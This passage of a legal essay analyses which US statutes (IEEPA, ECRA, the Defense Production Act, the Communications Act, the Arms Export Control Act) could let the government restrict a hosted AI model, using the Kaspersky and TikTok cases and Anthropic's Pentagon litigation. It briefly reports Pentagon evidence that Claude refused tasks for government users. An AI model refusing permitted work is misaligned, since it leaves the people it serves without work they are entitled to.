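Foreign users are a more natural target for IEEPA. In January 2021 President Trump used the IEEPA emergency over hacking to tell Commerce to write rules requiring American cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers. Commerce proposed rules in 2024 that would also make those companies report when a foreigner trains a large AI model with potential for malicious use. If Lutnick had relied on IEEPA in June, he could have avoided the argument over whether answering a prompt is an export, but he would have faced the one over informational materials.

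### The Kaspersky ban

Commerce has used IEEPA once to take a software product away from American users, a Russian product in 2024. A 2019 executive order and the rules that followed let the Secretary of Commerce ban technology that poses an undue or unacceptable risk if its maker or supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the foreign adversaries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, and includes artificial intelligence among the technologies covered.

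Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company, sold antivirus software through a subsidiary in Massachusetts. Antivirus software has to run at the core of the operating system, where it has access to everything on the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gave three reasons for concern: Russian law obliges the company to help the security services, its software could collect sensitive data about Americans, and the company could install malicious code or withhold updates. The bureau did not need to show that Kaspersky had done any of this, and it treated the product's effectiveness against viruses as irrelevant.

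The procedure took almost three years:

- *August 2021.* The Justice Department asked Commerce to review Kaspersky.
- *May 2022.* Commerce issued a subpoena, and met the company twice over the following months.
- *October 2023.* Commerce sent Kaspersky a provisional decision with its reasons.
- *January 2024.* Kaspersky replied in writing and proposed safeguards, which Commerce rejected as insufficient.
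- *June 2024.* Commerce announced the ban. Kaspersky could sign no new customers from July 20 and had to stop updates for existing ones on September 29.

International Trade Insights (2024) notes that the ban on Kaspersky was the first under the 2019 order. Kaspersky responded by closing its American business, and no court reviewed the ban.

In June 2026, Anthropic got a letter hours after a phone call, whereas Kaspersky, a Russian company, had received a statement of reasons, two meetings, a briefing and a chance to propose remedies. Defenders of the June order could fairly say that the Kaspersky process was far too slow for dealing with a jailbreak.

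These rules would give Commerce a good basis for acting against a model built by DeepSeek or another Chinese laboratory. They consider who developed the technology as well as who supplies it, so they could also cover an American company that ran a Chinese model on servers in Ohio. They would be harder to use against Anthropic. The rules treat a Chinese citizen without a green card as subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, and they count technology as that person's if he maintains or updates it. Read literally, they could make Fable 5 adversary technology because one Chinese engineer on a work visa helped maintain it. I doubt a court would accept this reading, and the Code of Federal Regulations would still require Commerce to find an unacceptable risk and give the company a chance to respond.

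The rules are also subject to IEEPA's limits because they are based on that statute. The bureau left Kaspersky's "purely informational or educational" services out of the ban, probably with the exemption in mind.

### A statute for getting more of something

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a poor tool for shutting anything down, because Congress wrote it to keep the military supplied. The President may require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before its other work. Under the U.S. Code, he may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary to promote the national defence.

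The allocation power comes closest to letting the government shut a model down. Commerce's regulations under the Act let officials issue a "directive" requiring a company to stop producing an item or to stop using a facility for a given purpose. In principle, an official could direct Anthropic to reserve all its computing power for defence work, and the hospital in Chicago would lose access to Fable 5 as a side effect.

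But the official would need to point to a genuine shortage. The President can use the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply (U.S. Code, 2010). That limit mentions only materials, so the government might argue that it doesn't cover a hosted model, which is a service. But Commerce's regulations close much of this gap by barring allocations that ration materials or services at the retail level. And the complaint in June was that too many people could use Fable 5, not that the Pentagon had too little access to it.

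Presidents have used the Act for other purposes. President Biden invoked it to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that has since been rescinded. When the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic earlier in 2026, it wanted to get a model on the military's terms. Lawfare says the Act's core powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories and fit awkwardly with a dispute about AI guardrails.

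The Defense Production Act's main powers may also lapse soon. They were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). An August draft of a stopgap spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the President signed the stopgap on September 2, with funding through December 11, so the Act probably now expires on that date too. The Act was still in use in October, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. A longer renewal is pending in the House, where a committee approved it 41–0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization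 Act of 2026*.

### Closing the wires in wartime

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only one of these laws that expressly lets the President close a communications facility inside the United States, whoever owns it. He may close radio stations after proclaiming war, a threat of war, a public disaster or some "other national emergency". He may close wire facilities only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States".

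Congress gave the president power over wire communications in January 1942. *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), a report by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, had recommended it eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The committee's members were thinking of telephone and telegraph companies, and no court has decided whether the power covers the internet.

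Fable 5 reaches users mostly over cables, so the stricter wartime condition would normally apply. (Every computer emits some radio waves, but the power to close a device, as opposed to a radio station, covers only devices suitable as long-range navigation aids.) The government would then have to argue that a data centre is a "facility or station for wire communication". The Act's definition of wire communication includes services incidental to transmission, which gives this argument some support. But Anthropic's servers compose replies rather than carry messages between other people, as a telephone exchange does.

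Even if the argument succeeded, the President's power would be crude, because closing a facility would also shut down everything else running there, including Anthropic's older models and quite possibly other companies' services. Closing one would make some sense if a foreign power were using American data centres to attack the country, but a jailbreak reported by Amazon is far less serious.

The section gives a company little help in court. It provides for compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, and an owner who finds the sum too low can take 75% and sue for the rest. It has no similar provision for a facility that the government merely closes. A company could not use the APA to challenge an order from the President personally, because he is not an "agency" under it. The company would have only the narrower claims, such as that he plainly exceeded the statute because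 no threat of war existed.

### Listing a model as a weapon

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President designate items as "defense articles" and require licences to export them. The State Department keeps the list of these items, known as the munitions list, and can add an item that provides a critical military or intelligence advantage. The list can include software. In the 1990s the department treated strong encryption programs as munitions, until President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export controls in 1996.

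Officials could try the same with a model that is good at breaking into networks. Mythos 5 would be an easier candidate than Fable 5, which Anthropic sold mainly for ordinary work. But listing would not solve the problem of the Chicago hospital, because the Act governs imports and exports, not sales between Americans. The department would still have to explain how answering a prompt exports a weapon or provides a military service to a foreigner.

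The Act is attractive to the government because the designation of an item as a defence article, in regulations made under the Act, "shall not be subject to judicial review". In 2021, when several states challenged the removal of 3D-printed gun files from the list, the Ninth Circuit held that courts could not review that decision either. A company could still bring constitutional claims, or argue that a private letter about one product isn't a regulation. Its position would be weaker than under most of the other laws here, but only regarding its foreign users.

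### The 2020 bans on TikTok and WeChat

The government has tried before to remove popular apps from Americans' phones. On August 6, 2020, President Trump signed orders under IEEPA against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and WeChat, a messaging app owned by Tencent. His officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or shape what they saw. In September the Commerce Department barred app stores from offering either app. It also barred companies from providing the hosting and network services the apps needed, with a later start date for TikTok. Americans could still have legally used both apps, but the apps would gradually have stopped working.

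WeChat's users, rather than its owner, sued to stop the ban. On September 19, the day before it was due to start, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked it. Many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for WeChat for talking to relatives in China, and she found serious questions about whether the ban restricted more speech than the danger justified. The government could, for example, have kept WeChat off official devices.

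The TikTok rulings matter more here because they rest on IEEPA itself. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app store ban on September 27, hours before it took effect. Government lawyers argued that Commerce was regulating business deals between companies, not the videos. Nichols relied on the statute's words "directly or indirectly", reasoning that cutting off the app would stop its users from sending films, photographs and text across borders. The lawyers also argued that the personal communications exemption did not apply, because users' messages had economic value to TikTok. Nichols replied that the exemption would then protect almost nothing, since providers nearly always get some value from carrying messages.

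In October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the hosting restrictions in a case brought by three people who made a living from TikTok videos. She too relied on the exemption for informational materials. Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions in December and added that Commerce had acted arbitrarily by not considering obvious alternatives.

None of the three judges had to find China harmless. Nichols accepted that the government had good evidence of a general Chinese threat, though he thought its evidence about TikTok was thinner. He could still rule against the ban because Congress had exempted a category of activity, and a serious danger does not remove a statutory exemption. This is one of the clearest examples of district judges enforcing a limit set by Congress against a President who invoked national security.

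These rulings were preliminary, however. President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021 while the government's appeals were pending, so no appeals court decided what the exemption covers.

### Congress passes a statute

In April 2024 Congress gave the executive the power that judges had found it lacked. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. He could also apply the law to other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, after public notice and a report to Congress. Any challenge had to be filed in the D.C. Circuit within a fixed time.

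TikTok could no longer argue that Congress had withheld the power, so it argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices assumed that the Act restricted speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. They found that the Act served an important interest in keeping the Chinese government from collecting data on 170 million American users, and that it did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. They gave considerable weight to the political branches' predictions about what China might do.

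The ruling was partly a victory for deference, but an Act of Congress supported the prediction, as in *Curtiss-Wright*. The justices also stressed that their holding was narrow and depended on TikTok's size and its vulnerability to control by a foreign adversary. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not relied on classified evidence that the government had shown the judges but not TikTok.

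### A law the President declined to enforce

TikTok stopped working for American users on the night of January 18 and came back the next day, after Trump promised to hold off enforcement. On January 20, his first day back in office, he ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He issued four more of these orders over the year. He didn't use the single extension that Congress had allowed, and when he first suspended enforcement, he didn't certify that a sale was in progress.

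Apple, Google and Oracle risked penalties under the Act of up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users, by continuing to work with TikTok. Attorney General Pam Bondi told the companies in letters that they had broken no law and that the Act had to give way to the President's core national security and foreign affairs powers. That is a remarkable claim about a statute the Supreme Court had just upheld, and it would fall into the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. In January 2026 a group of mostly American and allied investors took over TikTok's US business, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

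No court stopped any of this, mainly because hardly anyone could sue. To have standing, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury of his own. A company that the government shuts down clearly has one, but when the government leaves a company alone, it is hard to find anyone who does. Drafters of an AI statute would face the same problem. A developer could sue an official who restricted its model without meeting the statute's conditions, but possibly no one could sue a President who ignored a requirement to restrict dangerous models.

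### Why Anthropic is not TikTok

The biggest difference between TikTok and Anthropic is ownership. Because TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, the government could point to a foreign interest in property under IEEPA and later to control by a foreign adversary under the 2024 Act. It can point to neither with Anthropic. The Act would be a poor fit for a chatbot even if a Chinese company ran it, because it covers services on which users view content posted by other users.

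The danger is also different. Officials worried about what TikTok's owner might do with its access to Americans, whereas with Fable 5 they worried about what users might do with the model, which would be just as good at finding software flaws under a new owner. This weakens the analogy for the government, which cannot rely on *TikTok v. Garland*'s reasoning about foreign control. It also weakens the analogy for Anthropic, because a judge who thinks of a TikTok video as information may well hesitate to say the same of working attack code that a model writes on request. Whether code counts as speech is a separate dispute.

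The 2020 rulings also came in time partly because Trump announced the bans 45 days ahead, which let the challengers prepare. Lutnick's order, by contrast, took effect immediately.

Finally, the 2024 Act gave TikTok a way to keep operating, at least in principle, because ByteDance could sell it. Anthropic has no foreign parent to sell it, so if Congress wrote a similar law for American models, it would have to specify what else a company could do to get its model back online and who would decide whether it had done enough.

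## Whether a court may review an export control order

In 2020, Judge Nichols could consider whether Commerce had acted arbitrarily towards TikTok because the APA applies to actions under IEEPA. ECRA exempts actions taken under it from most of the APA, which gives the government its best procedural defence of the June order. Under section 4821(a) of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, "the functions exercised under this subchapter shall not be subject to" a list of APA sections that includes those on public comment, agency hearings and judicial review.

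BIS can issue a rule without publishing a draft first. More importantly, a court cannot set aside an export control under the APA for being arbitrary, badly explained or based on an ordinary misreading of the statute. A judge who agreed with most of the criticisms of Lutnick's letter could therefore still have to rule for him.

The clause leaves some checks in place. It does not mention section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request records. Commerce must still offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. The President must notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR, though a letter to one company probably isn't an amendment. The clause mentions only the APA, so it doesn't rule out every kind of lawsuit.

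A challenger might also argue that the clause doesn't apply. If answering a prompt is not an export, then restricting it is arguably not a function "under" ECRA. Lawfare made a similar argument about section 3252, one of the statutes behind the Pentagon's designation, whose bar on review covers only actions taken under its authority. The argument's weakness is that a judge would have to decide whether the order was lawful to determine whether she may review it. FedEx tried a version of this argument against Commerce in a footnote to a brief. The D.C. Circuit (2022) replied that FedEx had merely repackaged its main claim, and had in any case forfeited the point by not developing it.

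### What ultra vires review requires

FedEx had twice settled charges that it helped customers export goods without the required licences, paying $370,000 the first time and $500,000 the second. BIS holds companies liable for helping with an unlawful export even if they didn't know it was unlawful. FedEx sued, arguing that ECRA did not allow this.

The judges agreed that they could hear the claim, but only through ultra vires review, which is older than the APA. This requires a challenger to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory". An interpretation fails only if it is "utterly unreasonable". FedEx lost because ECRA requires wilfulness for criminal penalties but specifies no state of mind for civil ones.

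Eleven days later, the same court applied the test to a decision to restrict trade with one company. Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the US government says the authorities imprison Uyghurs and force them to work. In 2020 Commerce accused Changji of using forced labour and put it on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. Changji denied the accusation and asked for a preliminary injunction.

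Changji made a respectable textual argument that Congress had not allowed Commerce to list anyone for human rights abuses. ECRA requires the Secretary to list foreign persons who are a threat under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph of the statute.

Judge Gregory Katsas rejected this argument for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). He wrote that the provision on the list doesn't forbid other reasons for listing someone, and that section 4813(a)(16) lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act, unless the law prohibits it. He added that judges owe the executive extra deference when it interprets statutes on foreign policy and national security, which makes an already demanding test harder to meet. The panel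 refused the injunction because Changji was unlikely to win.

Both rulings bind federal trial judges in Washington. A judge in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters, could interpret ultra vires review more broadly, but would have to follow the Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court (2025) made a generous view of judicial review harder to defend in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. The commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Texas and a local business, Fasken, argued that the commission had no power to license private storage away from a reactor. The justices ruled six to three that neither could bring an ordinary challenge, because neither had been a party to the licensing proceeding. Texas and Fasken also had an ultra vires claim, which an appeals court had accepted.

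Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the challengers "basically dress up a typical statutory-authority argument as an ultra vires claim", and that this is largely why ultra vires claims rarely succeed. Quoting the D.C. Circuit, he called such claims "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The three dissenters would have ruled against the commission but also did not adopt the ultra vires argument. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports that at least two legal experts thought the decision might further restrict this kind of review.

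Kavanaugh also relied on Texas and Fasken having another way into court. That reason wouldn't count against a challenger to an export order, because in FedEx's case the government accepted that no alternative existed. But his warning about dressed-up arguments applies to the June order, since most complaints about it are typical arguments about statutory authority.

### Sorting the defects in the June order

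A challenger would have the easiest case against an ECRA order that cut off American citizens inside the United States, with no foreign person involved. The Act is about exports and foreign recipients, so a judge could find that the order exceeded it without settling any close question of interpretation. The official who phoned Anthropic on June 12 asked for something like this, but Lutnick confined his letter to foreign persons, which made it harder for a court to strike down.

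Of the letter's defects, the failure to identify the technology beforehand comes closest to a plain excess of power. Section 4817 requires a public process for identifying it, and there is no record of one. A judge could check this by reading the statute and asking Commerce when the process took place.

The government would reply that section 4817 requires the Secretary to control certain technologies but does not bar him from controlling others. Katsas read the Entity List provision the same way. A challenger could answer that Congress set no procedure for listing human rights abusers, but that it did set one in section 4817 and Lutnick skipped it.

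The D.C. Circuit noted in FedEx's appeal that in ultra vires cases, too, an agency has to defend its action on the grounds it gave at the time. No published account of Lutnick's letter shows him relying on section 4813(a)(16), so government lawyers might not be able to invoke it later.

A challenger who won on section 4817 would still face the second ground Lutnick cited, section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Critics object most to his applying that section worldwide. But it is BIS's own regulation, and Katsas doubted that violating a regulation can ever be ultra vires. He reasoned that Congress presumably wants courts to enforce the limits it sets itself, and that this logic does not naturally extend to limits an agency sets. The order's worldwide reach might well invalidate it under the APA, but could turn out to be irrelevant in ultra vires review.

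The claim that remote use is an export would probably count as a debatable reading of the law. BIS's old opinions on cloud computing are good evidence that the bureau once read the law differently, but a court would be looking for a prohibition by Congress. Someone challenging Lutnick's decision not to consult other departments would likewise need a provision that clearly required consultation. Kessler says the law didn't require it.

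Several commentators have pointed to the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Commerce lacked this power. Changji made the same kind of argument with stronger support, since both chambers had passed versions of a bill that would have written human rights abuses into the Entity List provision. Katsas answered that a new law could still be useful for settling a disputed point, and that an unenacted bill "obviously" creates no clear and mandatory command. The House's January vote on the Remote Access Security Act would therefore do little for a challenger.

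Showing that the evidence for the order was weak wouldn't help a challenger either. In an ordinary case, a judge would ask for the record behind Lutnick's finding about foreign military intelligence. But the D.C. Circuit held in Changji's case that ultra vires review gives judges "no occasion to flyspeck" an order's facts or its explanation.

The June order would more likely than not have survived a purely statutory challenge under the D.C. Circuit's precedents, even if the critics are right about what "export" means. A challenger's best hope would be a judge who considered the identification process mandatory and also found that section 744.22(b) could not support the order by itself.

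### Does *Loper Bright* change this?

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, two years after both export rulings. This removed one of the rulings' points of comparison, because the D.C. Circuit had described ultra vires review as even more favourable to the agency than *Chevron*.

A challenger could argue that a judge should now work out the best reading of ECRA for herself before asking how far Commerce departed from it. Roberts rested his decision on the APA, but he also drew on the tradition, going back to *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803, that judges say what the law is, which does not depend on the APA.

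*Loper Bright* might help challengers a little, because a judge who has worked out what "release" means is more likely to see Commerce's reading as plainly wrong than one who began by asking whether it was reasonable. But she would still need to find a clear and mandatory limit, and *Loper Bright* does not supply one. A year after that decision, the Supreme Court restated the narrow test in the nuclear case and did not suggest that *Loper Bright* had relaxed it. The more likely effect is a wider gap between BIS and other agencies. Most agencies have lost the benefit of the doubt on unclear statutes, but BIS keeps much of it because Congress removed its export work from the APA.

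### Constitutional claims

ECRA's exclusion is less likely to bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a CIA employee dismissed for being gay, the Supreme Court held that a statute doesn't bar such claims unless Congress clearly says so. Section 4821 doesn't mention constitutional claims. When FedEx argued that punishing it without proof of knowledge violated due process, the trial judge considered the claim on its merits but rejected it under a lenient test.

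A company can't avoid ECRA's exclusion simply by calling a statutory complaint a constitutional one. The Supreme Court ruled in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the separation of powers. It distinguished *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, in which the government had claimed no statutory authority. Lutnick did claim statutory authority, so Anthropic could not easily have used *Youngstown* to avoid the exclusion.

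Due process would have been a more promising claim. The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a fair chance to respond before it takes away someone's liberty or property, or soon afterwards in an emergency. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation in September 2026, it rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly explained its reasons and then given the company a fair chance to contest them.

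Commerce did less than that in June. The government could point out that Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence and that, as News Times reported, Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials three days later. But it is hard to contest a finding without knowing the facts behind it. The government could also argue that Anthropic had lost nothing the Constitution protects, since courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. That argument is stronger for future foreign sales than for existing contracts with American customers, although the government would say that Anthropic itself chose to suspend those.

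If Anthropic had won on due process, it would probably have received an explanation and a chance to reply, but Commerce could then have issued the same order again. A free speech claim could achieve more, because it might limit what Commerce may restrict as well as how it does so.

### Disobeying and waiting for the penalty

A company could also ignore the letter and argue in its defence that no licence was necessary. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, gave some support for this. He wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. (An API is the programming interface through which other companies' software uses a model.)

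The U.S. Code allows a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. If Commerce counted each foreign customer as one violation, a thousand customers could cost the company $300 million. Commerce can also bar the company from exporting anything ECRA controls. Civil liability doesn't depend on knowledge, so a sincere belief that hosted access is not an export would be no defence, though under BIS's guidelines a good-faith misreading is a reason for leniency.

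The company would get a hearing, but the Commerce Secretary may appoint the administrative law judge who conducts it. The company might not get ordinary court review afterwards, because the exception for civil penalties restores the APA's hearing rules but doesn't mention its rules on judicial review.

A criminal trial would give the company much better protection. Prosecutors would have to prove a wilful violation to a jury, and judges interpret criminal statutes for themselves. But individuals convicted under ECRA face up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would accept that risk to get a ruling on the word "export". Anthropic was in an especially poor position to take the risk, because its latest valuation was above $900 billion and it had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks before the letter arrived.

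### Letters and evidence that the public can't read

In 2009 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed the conviction of a man named Pulungan for trying to export riflescopes without a licence. The State Department had decided that the scopes were on the munitions list but had not published the decision. The court said that a designation "put in a desk drawer" and taken out only for a criminal trial resembled the tactics of totalitarian regimes. Export Law Blog's *Seventh Circuit Reverses Export Conviction In Rifle Scope Case* points out that the defendant could not have contested a published designation, and that the secrecy also made it hard to prove he had knowingly broken the law.

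That case arose under a different statute, and Anthropic could not have made quite the same complaint, because Lutnick addressed the letter to its chief executive. The objection is stronger for everybody else. The FedEx case shows that a company can be liable for helping with an export violation it knew nothing about. Suppose Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running, and an American law firm had shared its account with a colleague in Toronto on June 13. Commerce could have accused the firm of helping Anthropic to break a requirement the firm could not have read, because Bloomberg did not publish the letter until June 16. The judges rejected FedEx's argument about fair notice on the basis that ECRA and the regulations were public.

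The Freedom of Information Act is little help in a fast dispute. Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request, which is longer than the June order lasted, and they can withhold properly classified material. A lawsuit is a better way to get such a letter, because the government can hardly ask a judge to uphold an order it won't show her. The customer that sued on June 23 already had the text from the press.

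The evidence behind an export control order may be classified. Judges can read classified material in private without showing it to the challenger, as they have when companies and charities challenged asset freezes. This keeps the material secret, but the challenger cannot correct errors in evidence it hasn't seen. Prosecutors have less freedom to withhold evidence in criminal cases. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, they can offer the defence a summary in place of a secret document, but the judge can dismiss the charge if the summary isn't good enough for a fair trial.

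Judges can handle secret evidence, but in an ultra vires challenge to an export order under ECRA, they might never need to see the intelligence, because they would not be deciding whether the Secretary's facts were right. The government's argument from secrecy is therefore less important to export orders than it first appears. The intelligence would matter more to a constitutional claim, or when a judge weighed the harm that an injunction might do to national security.

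### How other security statutes provide for review

Congress dealt with the same problem differently for Section 4713, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic. A separate clause in Title 41 of the U.S. Code bars all judicial review, except that the supplier may petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The court must strike down an action that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the statute, procedurally improper or without substantial support in the record. The supplier sees the unclassified part of the record, but only the judges see the classified part, which stays under seal and goes back to the government after the case.

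| Law | Public comment | Review in court | Secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA | APA requirement excluded, but the Act requires comment on identifying emerging technology | APA review excluded; ultra vires and constitutional claims remain | Exclusion clause sets no procedure |
| Section 4713 | None, but the supplier gets notice and a chance to respond | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, on standards like the APA's | Judges only, under seal |
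| Atomic Energy Act | APA applies | APA applies | Separate procedures to protect restricted data |
| Defense Production Act | Its own rule of at least 30 days, with a waiver for temporary provisions | APA review not excluded | Public comment section sets no procedure |

By comparison, the Atomic Energy Act governs nuclear weapons secrets, yet *42 USC 2231* applies the APA to action under the act and requires the commission to write special procedures for protected information.

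Under Section 4713, Anthropic received a ruling on whether the government had enough evidence, which it probably could not have had under ECRA. Judge Katsas, who had declined to examine the facts about Changji's mill, went through the Pentagon's evidence in September, including occasions when Claude had refused tasks for government users. He found "ample support" for the designation and Anthropic lost, with one judge on the panel dissenting.

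### Should Congress keep the exclusion?

The exclusion is sensible. With a public comment period, foreign buyers would learn which products to stockpile before a control took effect. Most of those directly affected by a listing are foreign companies such as Changji, and if each could demand the full record, BIS would spend much of its time in court protecting its sources. When Congress passed ECRA, it kept an arrangement similar to one in the 1979 export statute. Even the APA exempts foreign affairs and military functions from its rules on public comment.

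Defenders can add that Congress supervises BIS directly, through letters like the one from the four House members and through its budget. According to S&P Global, when Kessler testified in July, his bureau was seeking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. That request gives legislators some leverage. Such oversight can change an agency's behaviour but can't restore a particular customer's access.

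Secrecy and speed are stronger reasons for letting BIS act without public comment than for preventing courts from checking its reasons afterwards. Review a month later doesn't slow an order down unless the judge suspends it. The arrangement also suits the June order poorly, because millions of Americans lost access to Fable 5 and the company threatened with penalties was American. The Cato Institute objected that so little was publicly known about the decision and called this a troubling sign for the rule of law.

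The exclusion also gives officials a reason to stretch ECRA. An official who restricts a model under IEEPA has to expect APA review, and one who acts under section 4713 a petition. An official who can describe the same restriction as an export control avoids both. Almost nobody could then enforce the careful procedure Congress set for identifying emerging technologies.

Congress could fix much of this without opening every listing to litigation. It could keep the exclusion for foreign companies but let an American company that receives an is-informed letter petition the D.C. Circuit, on the model of section 4713. Commerce could still issue the letter quickly, but it would have to write down its reasons and be ready to show the court its evidence.

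## How far courts defer: two opposite rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic brought two lawsuits over the Pentagon's supply chain designation. Judge Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company on nearly everything in one of them. Four weeks later, in September 2026, Anthropic lost the other, the section 4713 petition. No court has ruled on the June order itself, so these decisions are the closest evidence of how far judges will trust officials who call an American AI company a danger to national security.

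### From a contract term to a blacklist

The military has used Claude since 2024, and for most of that time officials had few complaints. Lin set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick and fire on a target without a person deciding. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude, so it could enforce these limits only through the contract.

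In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal decisions and surveillance. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary running the talks, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

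Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

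These threats are hard to reconcile, because if Claude was dangerous enough to remove from military systems, it made little sense to force Anthropic to keep supplying it. Hegseth never invoked the Act, but Lin later treated his threat to do so as evidence that he did not really fear sabotage. A defender could answer that if the military depends on a product, it has reason to worry that the supplier might withhold it.

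Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to do its accounts. Just Security pointed out that the law on supply chain risks gave Hegseth far less power than that.

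On March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designation under both section 3252 and section 4713. He relied mainly on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in the D.C. Circuit on March 9, because section 4713 petitions go to the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. She blocked the President's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

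On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, but agreed to move quickly. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military procurement during a conflict. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on Pentagon work, but other agencies could keep buying it.

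### Two definitions of the same phrase

Judges in both courts had to decide whether Anthropic was a "supply chain risk". Congress has defined that phrase twice.

| | Section 3252, which Lin applied | Section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit applied |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
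| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
| Warning the supplier | No hearing required, but the Secretary must explain himself to Congress | Required beforehand, unless the need is urgent |

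Congress passed the older law in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry had left the military open to attack. Two years later, Pentagon instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin concluded that section 3252 deals with covert attacks. She reasoned that a supplier that argues openly about contract terms does not become an adversary by being stubborn, because the word "adversary" would then place no real limit on the Secretary.

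Section 4713 dates from 2018 and does not mention adversaries, so Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, did not have to decide whether Anthropic was one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so both courts can be right on this point. An official who wants to exclude an American supplier now has good reason to use section 4713.

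### Does training a model "manipulate" it?

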